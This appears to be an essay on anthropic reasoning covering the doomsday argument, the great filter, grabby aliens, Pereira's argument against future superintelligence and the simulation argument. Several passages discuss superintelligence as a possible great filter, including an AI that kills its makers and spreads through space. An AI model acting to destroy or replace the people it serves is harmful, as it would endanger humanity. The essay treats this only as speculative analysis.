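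The earlier paper on Carter's argument reaches a similar result by a different method. It notes that Carter's published work compared theories rather than single events, and it applies SSA only to theories about the true chance of an early end. If every value of that chance from 0 to 100% is initially equally likely, our birth rank raises the expected chance from 50% to about 86%, using the same totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people. Leslie's version would give 99.9%. If we know the chance is between 5% and 20%, this method can never raise our estimate above 20%.

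Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, worked out how strong the effect is for other sizes. Let R be the number of people in a long-lived civilization divided by the number in a short-lived one. If every possible fraction of survivors is equally likely at first, the chance that our civilization will be long-lived is

$$P(\text{long-lived} \mid \text{early rank}) = \frac{1}{\ln R} - \frac{1}{R-1}$$

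When R is one million, this is about 7%. The logarithm makes the effect much milder than in Leslie's version, where even odds would become one in a million. The outlook is worse with several independent dangers, each treated the same way.

| Number of independent dangers | Chance of a long future before considering our rank | Chance afterward, if R is one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.2% |
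| 2 | 25% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

These figures depend heavily on how much probability we give to extreme possibilities. Gerig and colleagues point out that if we give even a one-in-a-million chance to the idea that only a billionth of civilizations grow large, our own chance of growing large is at most about one in a thousand, provided that large civilizations are populous enough.

SIA cancels this version too. In the example of the two laws, it first lowers the probability of the deadly law to about 10%, because fewer people exist under it, and our early rank then raises it back to 50%. Knobe and colleagues grant this but set SIA aside, citing the presumptuous philosopher. But SIA can also raise the estimated risk, since together with the lack of any sign of alien civilizations it supports a late great filter, a step still ahead of us that almost no civilization gets past.

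Simpson argues that SIA does not help even here. A large total number of observers could come from a few huge civilizations or from many small ones, so favoring large totals gives no reason to expect huge civilizations. This argument would work if a universe under the deadly law had about nine times as many civilizations as one under the mild law, making the totals equal. But nobody has suggested why a law about the dangers of technology should affect how many planets produce intelligent life. If the number of civilizations is the same under both laws, SIA cancels the shift.

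Gerig has a more interesting reason for accepting universal doomsday. He thinks you are more likely to exist if there are more people, but only up to a point. In a universe so large that every possible person almost certainly exists, you would exist under either law. SIA then no longer favors the mild law, but your early rank still favors the deadly one. The weak step is his further assumption that your present life is randomly selected from all the lives you have across the universe, including ones late in a galactic civilization. If a person born in such a civilization, with none of your memories, would not be you, then all your lives are early under both laws, and your rank is not evidence for either.

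The doomsday argument's conclusion may also be implausible. Olum estimates in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that for most individuals to live in small civilizations like ours, no more than about one civilization in a billion could become large. He finds it hard to imagine that war, natural disasters and a lack of interest in growth could stop all the others, and the doomsday argument doesn't identify a cause that would. This could be a sign of a terrible danger that nobody has thought of, or a reason to doubt that we are a random sample from all observers.

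### Sorting the technologies

Knobe and colleagues use their distinction to give practical advice. If you accept universal doomsday, you should worry more that the process that forms solar systems leaves many undetected asteroids, but no more than before about the orbit of a particular asteroid. You should also worry more that supernovae are deadlier than we believe, but no more than before that a particular nearby star will explode. The same distinction applies to technologies that could end humanity.

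| Technology | A danger for civilizations everywhere | A danger for ours alone |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered biology | Any species that can edit genes can cheaply make organisms that nobody can contain | One laboratory releases one pathogen |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Self-copying machines can outcompete natural life | One government uses such machines in a war |
| Superintelligence | Nearly every way of building one produces a system that its makers cannot control | One company skips a safety test |

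The argument would raise the probabilities in the middle column but not those in the last. Engineered biology poses dangers of both kinds. A virus that depends on a peculiarity of human cells is no threat to species on other planets, so our birth rank is no evidence about how deadly it could be. A mirror bacterium might be a threat wherever life uses only one of the two mirror-image forms of its molecules. Limits on self-copying machines or on the control of intelligent systems probably come from physics and mathematics, which are the same everywhere. Someone who accepts the universal doomsday argument therefore has more reason to raise her estimates for nanotechnology and superintelligence than for a pathogen specific to humans.

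An accident can also be an instance of a general tendency. One company's decision to skip a test is local, but if competition leads developers on most planets to skip tests, the tendency is universal. A particular war is also local, but it could reflect a universal tendency of tool-using species to destroy themselves in wars.

### The resolution of UN++

Before setting priorities in this way, we should check whether the reasoning behind it gives sensible advice in a simpler case. Bostrom imagines a powerful and stable world government, UN++, in the year 2100. Astronomers warn it of possible gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of occurring, that would damage human settlements without killing everyone. The government resolves that, if a burst happens, it will found enough space colonies to make the total number of humans who ever live many times larger. Everyone knows it will keep its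 word.

Take a single burst, and suppose that the colonies would make the total a thousand times larger. By SSA, the people of 2100 were a thousand times less likely to find themselves so early in history if the burst happens. The probability of the burst therefore falls from 90% to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1} \approx 0.9\%$$

This repeats the section's first calculation, with the burst in place of the long future. The government seems to have protected itself by passing a resolution, even though the radiation may have started traveling toward Earth centuries ago. Lacki counts such influence over past events among the paradoxes that SSA can produce.

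A defender can say that the resolution only gives the government news that the burst is unlikely and doesn't prevent it, and that a government that wants to cause good outcomes has no reason to pass resolutions for the sake of good news. But once the resolution is in force, for whatever reason, the government still has to decide whether to pay for shelters. Shelters worth building against a 90% risk may not be worth building against a 0.9% risk. If the same situation arose in a thousand separate worlds, the burst would strike about 900 of them, and the governments that had trusted SSA would have no shelters.

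Under the other rules, the government should build them. SIA restores the 90%, and Thomas would keep the credence equal to the known chance throughout. Bostrom can also avoid the strange result by letting the reference class vary, so that people in 2100 need not count the later colonists in their class. But if we leave our distant descendants out of our own class, the doomsday argument also loses its force.

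Alien civilizations weaken the effect. If the reference class includes a vast number of observers elsewhere, the new colonies hardly change its size, and the probability of the burst stays close to 90%. Universal doomsday might therefore seem to pass the test, since no single government can change the average size of civilizations across the universe.

It fails if the governments all think alike. In the example of the two laws, suppose every civilization resolves to grow to 200 quadrillion people instead of 200 trillion if it finds that the law is deadly and survives. Early observers are then much rarer under the deadly law than under the mild one, and SSA lowers the probability of the deadly law from 90% to 0.9%. Yet the law is a fact about nature, fixed before any of these governments existed. A real government that used SSA to decide how much to spend on protection from a new technology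 would have to adjust its budget to how large it thought distant civilizations planned to grow if they survived.

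## The silent sky and dangers that may lie ahead

The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels the doomsday argument, but it leads to its own warning when we consider that nobody has detected another civilization. One possible reason is that nearly all civilizations end soon after they reach our stage.

### The great filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) observes that life on Earth has spread into every place it could reach. A few colonists could continue this in space even if everyone else stayed home. He gives our descendants more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of spreading outward at nearly the speed of light within a million years, and he expects such colonists to leave visible marks, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Civilizations that began a few million years before ours would have had time to do the same. Yet astronomers can explain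 what they observe as dead matter, so apparently none of the billion trillion stars in the visible universe has given rise to such an expansion.

Hanson uses the term "great filter" for whatever stops nearly all dead matter from giving rise to life that spreads through space. He lists nine steps on the way: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and expansion through space. If the improbable steps are behind us, we are rare and lucky, but if the improbable step is the last one, we are about to face whatever stopped other civilizations.

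This makes most discoveries of alien life bad news. Microbes on Mars that evolved independently of life on Earth would show that the early steps are easy, which would leave more of the filter for the later steps. In *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, Hanson (2021) extends the point to every sign of aliens short of a huge civilization.

Life appeared soon after the Earth cooled, but this doesn't prove that the step was easy. Hanson explains why with an example about locks. If you have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and they normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, you will nearly always fail. In the rare cases when you succeed, the last three locks take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, so the 100-hour lock takes no longer than the 10-hour one. Similarly, on a planet where evolution finished in time, the dates in the fossil record don't show which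 of the hard steps was hardest.

Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in biology. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers two candidates there, the genetic code and symbolic language.

### What the silence shows by itself

The silence is surprising only if we had reason to expect other civilizations. That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that have planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by the time a civilization stays detectable. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) object to using a single number for each factor when some are uncertain by many powers of ten. Using realistic ranges instead, they find a substantial probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

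Suppose you think there is a 10% chance, whether life is common or rare, that some danger ahead stops practically every civilization. If life were common and there were no such danger, we would see somebody. The silence rules out that combination and leaves the others in their original proportions. If you began 99.9% sure that life is common, the probability of the danger rises from 10% to 99%, but if you thought life was equally likely to be common or rare, it rises only to 18%. In the second case, rare life is the likelier explanation, and Sandberg's popular overview, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, accordingly describes the silence as support for an early filter.

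### Counting the planets like ours

Katja Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, argued that the danger is greater than this once we take our own existence into account. One hypothesis is that the filter is early, so that one in 1,000 planets that could support life reaches our stage, and all of those civilizations survive and spread. Another is that the filter is late, so that every such planet reaches our stage, but only one civilization in 1,000 survives and spreads. Both hypotheses predict the same silence, because in each case one planet in 1,000 produces a civilization that spreads.

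They differ in how many civilizations are where we are now. For every 1,000 planets there is one such civilization if the filter is early and 1,000 if it is late. SIA therefore turns even odds into

$$P(\text{late filter}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1000}{0.5 \times 1000 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 99.9\%$$

Our chance of surviving falls from about 50% to about 0.2%.

The huge populations of surviving civilizations don't change this result. *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* shows why with three worlds, each with three planets and three stages of life. One planet in each world reaches the last stage. In the first world, the filter stops the other two before the first stage; in the second, between the first and second stages; and in the third, between the second and third. Counting every planet at every stage it reaches gives the worlds odds of 3:5:7. But we know we are at the middle stage, and counting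 only the planets that reach it gives 1:1:3, which favors the late filter.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the answer depends on the reference class. Suppose a civilization that dies out has 200 billion members in total, and one that survives has 200 trillion. If the class includes everyone who ever lives, one person in 1,000 is among the first 200 billion members of their civilization when the filter is early, and about half are when it is late. Our early position then favors the late filter by 500 to one, as in the universal doomsday argument. If the class includes only people at our stage, the odds stay even.

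| Rule, with very many planets | Probability of the late filter |
|---|---|
| SSA, class of people at our stage | 50% |
| SSA, class of everyone who ever lives | 99.8% |
| SSA together with SIA | 99.9% |

Grace also tested Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, and reports in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that all three approaches broadly point to larger filters ahead. The first row of the table is an exception because it uses the same narrow reference class that produces the anthropic shadow. People who use that class can ignore Grace's warning, but they must accept that past survival may hide danger. Adopting SIA removes the shadow, but then the warning applies in full.

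SIA also removes the reassurance that Sandberg and colleagues offer. The next table again uses the danger with a 10% prior, and assumes that a universe where life is common has a million times as many civilizations at our stage as one where life is rare.

| Initial probability that life is rare | Danger, given the silence | Danger, given the silence and SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | over 99.9999% |
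| 50% | 18% | 99.999% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 99% |

In the last row, a biologist who was nearly certain that life is rare ends up nearly certain that we face destruction, without having learned anything new about biology or any weapon. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* extends this reasoning. If microbes can travel between stars, there may be a billion times more civilizations, so SIA favors that possibility even if life hardly ever starts. This makes the silence harder to explain. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) concludes that anyone who accepts SIA needs some mechanism that suppresses observers, and counts this as tacit support for its own candidate, a destructive infection of the cosmos. A critic of SIA could instead conclude that SIA may be wrong, because it predicts a crowded universe and we see an empty one.

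One can also accept SIA without concluding that the filter is probably late. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* notes that advanced civilizations may simulate people like us. If each surviving civilization simulates a million civilizations at our stage, then for every 1,000 planets, 1,001,000 civilizations have our evidence when the filter is late and 1,000,001 have it when the filter is early. The probability of a late filter drops from 99.9% back to about 50%. Nearly all of the people counted are then in simulations, which is a separate reason for doubt about their future.

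### What a late filter has to do

A technology can be the late filter only if nearly every civilization discovers it, it stops nearly all of them, and it leaves no successor that spreads visibly. The fraction it stops must be extremely high. If a million civilizations had reached our stage close enough for us to see what became of them, and each had a three-in-a-million chance of expanding, there would be a 95% chance that at least one expanded. A weapon that destroys 99% of civilizations is a poor explanation of an empty sky, even though it is a catastrophe for almost everyone who builds it.

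The filter could consist of several dangers. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that it reflects the overall odds of surviving in a generally dangerous universe, with no single lethal step. If ten independent dangers each spared one civilization in four, about one in a million would survive all ten.

**Engineered pathogens** plausibly meet the first condition, since a species that understands its own heredity can probably alter its diseases. The second is harder to meet, because a pathogen would have to reach remote islands, polar stations and submarines, and kill even people who happen to be resistant. A few thousand survivors might rebuild, and a delay of 10,000 years would hardly matter on the timescale of interstellar travel. A mirror bacterium that also destroyed crops and wild plants would leave fewer refuges. A virus wouldn't build anything visible after killing us, but it may leave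 other animals that could evolve intelligence and succeed us. Hanson estimates that the Earth will stay suitable for life for roughly another 300 million years, and that our ancestors passed at most one hard step by trial and error in the last 100 million.

**Self-copying nanotechnology** does better on the second condition. Machines that consumed the whole biosphere would leave no refuge and no animals to start again. If such machines are possible, other civilizations can presumably build them too. But Hanson expects colonists to travel as self-reproducing machines weighing less than a kilogram, so nanotechnology could help civilizations spread as well as kill them. To be the filter, it would have to destroy nearly all of them before any of their machines left their home planet, and the remaining machines would have to stay there permanently.

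**Superintelligence** has an advocate in the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. He argues that AI improves much faster than spaceflight, which has to contend with energy, materials and the harshness of space. A civilization will therefore face superintelligence while it still lives on one planet and has no backup. Even earlier, AI in weapons could turn a conflict into nuclear war. Garrett concludes that technical civilizations typically last only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the number detectable in the Milky Way at any time is

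$$N \approx 0.01 \times L$$

where L is that lifetime in years. This gives one or two civilizations, and radio telescopes that view a small patch of sky would probably miss them. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) makes a related case that accelerating technology shortens the period in which we could detect a civilization at all.

A short lifetime explains the absence of radio signals much better than the absence of colonies. The same formula implies one new civilization every 100 years, or about 100 million over ten billion years. If one in a million had survived longer, a hundred civilizations would have had the chance to settle the galaxy. Garrett also notes that biologists favor values many orders of magnitude lower for the origin of life and intelligence. If the product of those factors is ten million times smaller, then even civilizations that last a million years would give N = 0.001,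 and we wouldn't need AI to explain the silence.

The third condition causes the most trouble. Hanson once remarked in passing that the disaster ahead can't be an unfriendly superintelligence, because we should be able to see one. An AI that kills its makers and then gathers resources across space is an expanding civilization of the kind the filter prevents. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), which credits Grace with a fuller treatment, concludes that the more we believe in a late filter, the less we should believe that expanding AI is the main danger. In the example with 1,000 planets, the late hypothesis allows only one civilization in 1,000 to produce anything that spreads, whether people or machines. So if that hypothesis is right, our chance of being killed by an expanding AI is at most 0.1%. If the filter is early, every civilization at our stage produces something that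 spreads, and we can't tell from the silence whether its makers are still alive.

Garrett accepts that machine civilizations would be well suited to space travel. His filter therefore has to destroy the machines along with their makers. A nuclear war that AI systems escalate might destroy both, but a superintelligence that killed us with a virus would leave the machines intact.

Two papers from 2026 try to explain why the machines might be absent or invisible. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, proposes that civilizations die out through falling populations, and that their machines remain unconscious tools that stop working when nobody is left. But a probe could copy itself without being conscious, as plants do, and one group that kept having children could outlast the decline. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies to Garrett that a civilization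 with AI and autonomous industry would have good reasons to send out at least small probes, archives or "seed" systems, and that these could be quiet. If most AI systems expand this way, the empty sky is weaker evidence against a superintelligence that replaces its makers. But even one system that used whole stars would be conspicuous, so the explanation works only if nearly all of them expand quietly.

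### Civilizations already on their way

Grace's objection to AI as the filter also assumes that we would see an expanding AI before it reached us, which depends on its speed. Jay Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, model civilizations that appear at random in space and then expand in all directions at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. Of the expansions whose light has had time to reach us, a share v³ would already have reached us too. At half the speed of light, the remaining 87.5% would be visible before they arrived. At 90% of the speed of light, that share falls to 27%, and at 99% to only 3%. Nobody like us is left to search the sky in places that expanding civilizations have already reached, so the fastest ones are the hardest to rule out by searching.

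*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) uses alien civilizations to explain why we appeared so early. "Loud" or "grabby" aliens expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, while quiet aliens don't do all three. If evolution must pass six hard steps, the chance of finishing in time grows roughly as the sixth power of the time available, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has about a million times the chance. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear long after ours. Loud aliens would explain our early arrival, because any civilization that finds the universe empty must appear before they fill it.

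This account implies that the silence is temporary but leaves our own prospects open. Hanson and colleagues consider the possibility that grabby civilizations grow out of more common, non-grabby ones. If one in ten of those becomes grabby, the danger or reluctance ahead of us is modest, and if one in a million does, it is enormous. The deadline may also explain less than it seems to. In the toy model in Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, the effect is present but weak. Cook also notes that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA, and he compares the results under SIA and under a decision-theoretic approach that Finnveden applied in 2019.

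People who distrust SIA can use the decision-theoretic approach and ask which policy works best if every civilization in our position adopts it, rather than how likely the late filter is. In the case with 1,000 planets, a precaution that is useful only against a late filter helps 1,000 civilizations if the filter is late and wastes the money of one if it is early. With a credence of 50% in a late filter, someone who wants the best total result will choose as if it were 1,000 times as likely as an early one, while someone who wants the best average will act on even odds.

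Olson and Ord apply SIA to the full model. They let γ stand for the rate at which civilizations like ours appear, and q for the fraction that go on to expand. The number of civilizations that find themselves in empty space today is proportional to $\gamma e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}$, where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the share of space that nobody has yet occupied. Since γ is extremely uncertain, they treat every tenfold range of it as equally likely. Averaging over all values then gives

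$$\int_0^\infty \gamma e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}\,\frac{d\gamma}{\gamma} = \frac{1}{q v^3 s}$$

A person who accepts SIA should therefore divide her prior probability for each value of q by q, and for each value of v by v³. SIA favors a universe with many civilizations like ours, and such a universe can stay mostly empty only if few of them expand or they expand slowly. If q is equally likely beforehand to be 1 or 0.001, the probability of 0.001 rises to 99.9%, the same as in Grace's argument. *SIA won't doom you* objected that Grace ignored time, although we know roughly how old the galaxy is. Olson and Ord include the present age of the universe, but it doesn't affect the answer.

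A low q could mean that civilizations go extinct, but it could also mean that they give up advanced technology or choose to stay at home. If travel between galaxies is too slow or too hard, the model reduces to one in which SIA leaves the prior for q unchanged. Hanson made a similar point in 1998, observing that if space travel is practically impossible, we may have a good chance of surviving even though we have little chance of leaving.

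The effect on speed is even stronger. If speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light seem equally likely at first, SIA favors the slower one by 729 to one. Olson and Ord regard this as a falsifiable prediction about technology and compare it with Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to a nearby star at 20% of the speed of light.

A search of distant galaxies would change these odds even if it found nothing, because slow civilizations are the ones we should be able to see. In the paper's model, if a search able to detect a tenth of the visible expansions found none, the odds would fall from 729 to one to about 7.5 to one. If a perfect search found none, the odds would be even. But an empty result would not change the pessimistic estimate of q, because the number of expansions we expect to see depends on γ and q only through their product.

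Humanity could improve that estimate only by getting through the dangers itself. The probability that we develop the means to expand and survive the dangers on the way is roughly proportional to q. If we succeed, we multiply by q, which cancels the earlier division and restores the original prior.

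## What being human suggests about superintelligence

The previous arguments relied on counting people and civilizations like ours, but most minds that ever exist may be artificial. According to *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025), if civilizations commonly build machine minds that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer in a large universe might well be a machine. In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Toby Pereira (2017) starts instead from the fact that we are human. Pereira argues that because we should expect to be typical, superintelligences probably do not account for most of the conscious experience in the universe, most likely because hardly anyone builds them.

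### Weighting minds by size

Animals pose a problem for this reasoning. If there are 1,000 conscious animals for every human, a random conscious being is human only about 0.1% of the time, so we are already far from typical. One could exclude animals from the reference class by assuming that nothing below human level is a true observer, but *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (2020) disputes that assumption. Pereira also wants the widest possible class, every conscious observer in all of space and time.

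He therefore weights each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it, and calls this rule the super-strong self-sampling assumption (SSSSA). In his analogy, water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land is, even though there are more countries than oceans. If a human mind is 1,000 times as large as an average animal's, half the experience in the example is human, and we are typical after all. The weighting also avoids a sudden jump at the edge of consciousness, where a creature with a trace of awareness would otherwise count as much as a person.

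Nobody knows how large different minds are. Pereira suggests measuring their size by Φ, the measure of consciousness in integrated information theory. This is an awkward choice for him because Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, holds that conventional digital computers have almost no Φ, whatever software they run.

Size weighting also lacks the support that betting gives to the ordinary self-sampling assumption (SSA). Imagine a dungeon in which 99 human-sized prisoners have blue cells and one mind, 9,900 times as large, has a red one. None of them knows their cell's color or their relative size. Under size weighting, each should be 99% confident of red, but if they all bet on red, 99 of the 100 lose. A defender of size weighting can answer that red is the right guess for 99% of the experience in the dungeon, but needs a reason to count experience instead of bettors.

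### From one superintelligence to very many

Pereira borrows the term AI++ from the philosopher David Chalmers. It means an AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises.

1. If we create one AI++, then we or other AI++s will create many.
2. If there are many AI++s, they will dominate conscious experience.
3. By SSSSA, AI++s probably do not dominate conscious experience.

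He concludes that we will probably not create one. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the number of systems in the first premise, since a single AI that kept enlarging itself could dominate as thoroughly as many separate ones. Even a few could dominate if they outlasted humans and animals.

Pereira gives no probabilities, but we can estimate some. Suppose a civilization that builds superintelligence produces a million times as much conscious experience as one that doesn't. If one civilization in 1,000 built it, human-level experience would make up only 0.1% of the total. It would make up half only if about one in a million did. If we start by assuming that every possible fraction of civilizations that build superintelligence is equally likely, the formula that Gerig and colleagues derived for universal doomsday also applies here. Our own chance of building it then falls from 50% to about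 7%. If the ratio is $10^{39}$ instead of a million, the chance is still about 1%. Pereira's "probably" is therefore justified if we accept his premises, but near-certainty would need a more pessimistic prior.

The argument doesn't identify what would stop us. Pereira mentions that we might destroy ourselves, or that superintelligence might be much harder to create than some people imagine. A galaxy full of ordinary humans would also satisfy his third premise, although the doomsday argument counts against that possibility because our birth rank is early.

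His weighting also leads him to expect human-level intelligence to evolve fairly often on planets with animals. If it were very rare, most experience in the universe would belong to animals, and being human would be unlikely. If such intelligence does evolve fairly often, the fact that we see no other civilizations would suggest a late great filter.

### Human-level AI in late 2026

Pereira infers that human-level AI is less likely too. Learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely that the road is at least 10 miles long. Similarly, if AI will stop short of superintelligence, it might stop at any earlier point, including before human level.

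Suppose someone thinks AI has a 20% chance of stalling below human level, a 20% chance of stalling between human level and superintelligence, and a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence. If the argument divides the odds of superintelligence by 100, their probability that AI reaches at least human level falls from 80% to 51%, which is still above one-half, as Pereira says it could be.

This gives us a way to test the argument. If AI reaches human level, the evidence against the argument is about 1.6 to one, because people who reject it gave this an 80% chance and people who accept it gave only 51%. If we divide the distance from human level to superintelligence into ten steps, with AI equally likely to stall at each, and AI gets through nine of them, the evidence against the argument grows to nearly ten to one.

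By October 2026, AI systems matched or surpassed skilled people on many tasks in mathematics and programming, though people still disagreed about whether any system had reached human level overall. This is weak evidence against Pereira's argument. It makes an early stall less likely, but AI could still stall at or slightly above human level. Anyone who still accepts the argument has to expect either that something will stop AI before it reaches superintelligence or that superintelligent machines will not be conscious.

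In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) discusses an argument that human-level AI is achievable. Evolution produced human intelligence without aiming for it, so engineers should be able to produce it too, since they can search more efficiently. But because of the selection effect described in the first section, our existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Progress in AI is better evidence of the difficulty, because our existence did not guarantee that any AI system would work.

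### If the machines are not conscious

The forum post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* also starts from how surprising it is to be human, but concludes instead that AI may take over the future without being conscious. In that case, nobody should expect to be an AI. The author calls this a musing and puts little weight on it.

Pereira considers the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a well-known argument that digital computers cannot be conscious. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for answering questions written in Chinese. The person gives good answers without understanding them, and Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand anything either. Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything, but the brain they make up does. He adds that Searle thinks machines built more like brains could be conscious.

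That reply shows that a superintelligence could be conscious, but the second premise requires conscious ones to be common. Suppose someone assigns a 30% chance to a future full of conscious superintelligences, 30% to one full of unconscious superintelligences, and 40% to one with no superintelligence. SSA nearly eliminates the first possibility. The probability of superintelligence then falls only from 60% to 43%, because unconscious machines are not observers, so our being human is not evidence against a future full of them.

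### Doom without extinction

Another response is to exclude superintelligences from the reference class because they differ too much from us. The class might instead contain every conscious being with roughly human intelligence. Our being human is then no evidence against superintelligence, but the doomsday argument still favors futures in which few more beings like us will exist. For example, humans could go extinct, gradually alter themselves until their descendants no longer belong to the class, or be replaced by digital minds of a different kind.

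The doomsday argument does not change the odds of early extinction relative to early replacement if both futures contain equally many people like us. Suppose we begin with a 10% chance of early extinction, a 30% chance of early replacement and a 60% chance of a long future for people like us. If the argument divides the odds of the long future by 1,000, extinction rises to about 25% and replacement to about 75%. Both count as doom in the argument's sense, but after replacement a civilization may flourish for billions of years.

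Saad points out that people who take the doomsday argument seriously have a reason to aim for humanity's replacement by conscious digital minds that live valuable lives and fall outside our reference class. If the argument is right, this is one of the few outcomes that are both good and reasonably probable. But he also describes a terrible version of this outcome, in which we fill the galaxy with digital minds that are unconscious because of a design flaw, and nobody is left to notice the mistake.

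Redesigning our descendants for this reason would be strange. The boundary of a reference class is part of a rule for forming beliefs, so moving our descendants across it would not make any pathogen less deadly.

### Knowing that you are human

The self-indication assumption (SIA) offsets Pereira's effect, as it offsets the doomsday argument. A commenter on *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* compares two equally likely universes. In each, $10^{11}$ humans live and build an AI that kills them. The AI in the first universe is conscious and multiplies into $10^{50}$ minds, while the AI in the second is unconscious. Under SSA alone, a human should favor the second universe by about $10^{39}$ to one. Adding SIA makes the odds even, because it favors the first universe for its larger population. The commenter thinks even odds are right, since each universe contains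 the same number of humans.

Another commenter objected that almost no observers are wrong if we count the AI minds too. But the AI minds know that they are AI, so they know which universe they are in. Counting them makes SSA look accurate only by including observers who never face the human's question.

Saad calls favoring populous hypotheses "number boosting" and adds that a person can do it less strongly than SIA does. A mild version would offset only part of Pereira's shift, but it would avoid the presumptuous philosopher's extreme confidence.

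The deeper objection is that typicality is a bad rule for someone who already knows what she is. Pereira defends it with the example of a gene that slightly alters color vision. Suppose 95% of people have one variant and 5% have the other, and a test tells you which variant you have but not which is common. You should then be 95% confident that yours is the common one. This seems right, but anyone who took the test could have gotten either result, whereas no superintelligence could have found itself with a human's memories and wondered whether its kind was common.

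His other defense concerns Boltzmann brains, brains formed by random fluctuations of matter. In some theories of the universe, they would vastly outnumber ordinary brains. Pereira argues that without assuming typicality, we would have no basis for believing that we are not Boltzmann brains. But he also notes that nearly all of them would have incoherent experiences, unlike ours. If a theory implied that even coherent Boltzmann brains outnumbered us, we would have to ask which of the beings with our experiences we were, a much narrower question than whether we are typical of all conscious beings.

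*Antropocentric Bias* raises the related difficulty that either observers are metaphysically special or there is no reason to privilege one physical pattern over another. Pereira needs a reason to sample by conscious experience, but SSSSA assumes there is one.

### Minds that seem to live now

A simulated person could have the same evidence you have, which makes simulations different from superintelligences. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer running a detailed enough copy of a brain's processes would be conscious. He then argues that at least one of three statements is true:

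- Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to reach technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilizations run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilizations that reach maturity, $f_I$ the fraction of those that want to run such simulations and can, and $N_I$ the average number of simulated histories that each of these runs. The simulated fraction of people like us is

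$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P f_I N_I}{f_P f_I N_I + 1}$$

Suppose one civilization in 1,000 reaches maturity, and one in 1,000 of those runs a billion simulations. Then about 99.9% of people like us live in simulations.

Bostrom argues that someone who accepts this fraction should be 99.9% confident that she lives in a simulation. He assumes only what he calls a bland indifference principle, which applies when we have no information about which group we belong to. The doomsday argument treats us as a random sample of people from every date, even though we know when we live, and Pereira's argument includes machines in the sample, even though we know we are human. One can therefore reject both and still accept Bostrom's argument.

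Bostrom (2025) argues in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* against assuming that we are an early generation that will build the simulations later, because if everyone with experiences like ours assumed this, nearly all of them would be wrong. This is true only if the simulations eventually exist, which the simulation argument leaves open. Bostrom gives a "substantial probability" to our being simulated but declines to name a number.

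We can see how simulations change the case against superintelligence by comparing two futures that seem equally likely at first. In one, humanity ends after 100 billion people. In the other, 100 trillion superintelligences follow those people. We can suppose either that these superintelligences run no simulations or that they simulate 1,000 complete human histories.

| Rule | Probability of the superintelligent future, no simulations | The same, with 1,000 simulated histories |
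|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of all conscious minds | 0.1% | 33% |
| SSA, class of people with lives like ours | 50% | 50% |
| SSA together with SIA | 50% | 99.9% |

If a superintelligent civilization simulates lives like ours, about half the minds in that future have such lives, which nearly removes SSA's objection to superintelligence. Under SIA, the simulations reverse the result and favor superintelligence. But someone who accepts the 99.9% probability of superintelligence should also be almost certain that she is simulated. The superintelligent civilization would then exist outside her world, and its existence wouldn't imply that people in her world will build superintelligence.

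### The cost of simulating people

Pereira doubts that simulated minds will be numerous enough to matter. A computer cannot perform extra operations by running a simulation. It cannot simulate even the room it stands in at full speed, because the simulated room would have to contain the same computer running the same simulation, and so on forever. A simulated universe must therefore be simpler than the real one or run more slowly, and each simulation within a simulation will probably contain fewer minds.

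Bostrom's proposal avoids most of this computation by simulating brains in detail and the rest of the world only as far as people would notice. He estimates that a brain performs $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. For 100 billion people who each live 50 years, the total is about $10^{34}$ to $10^{37}$ operations, roughly fifteen times what his paper states. The difference hardly matters, because a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform $10^{42}$ operations a second. Even at the higher estimate, it could simulate all of these lives in about 15 millionths of a second.

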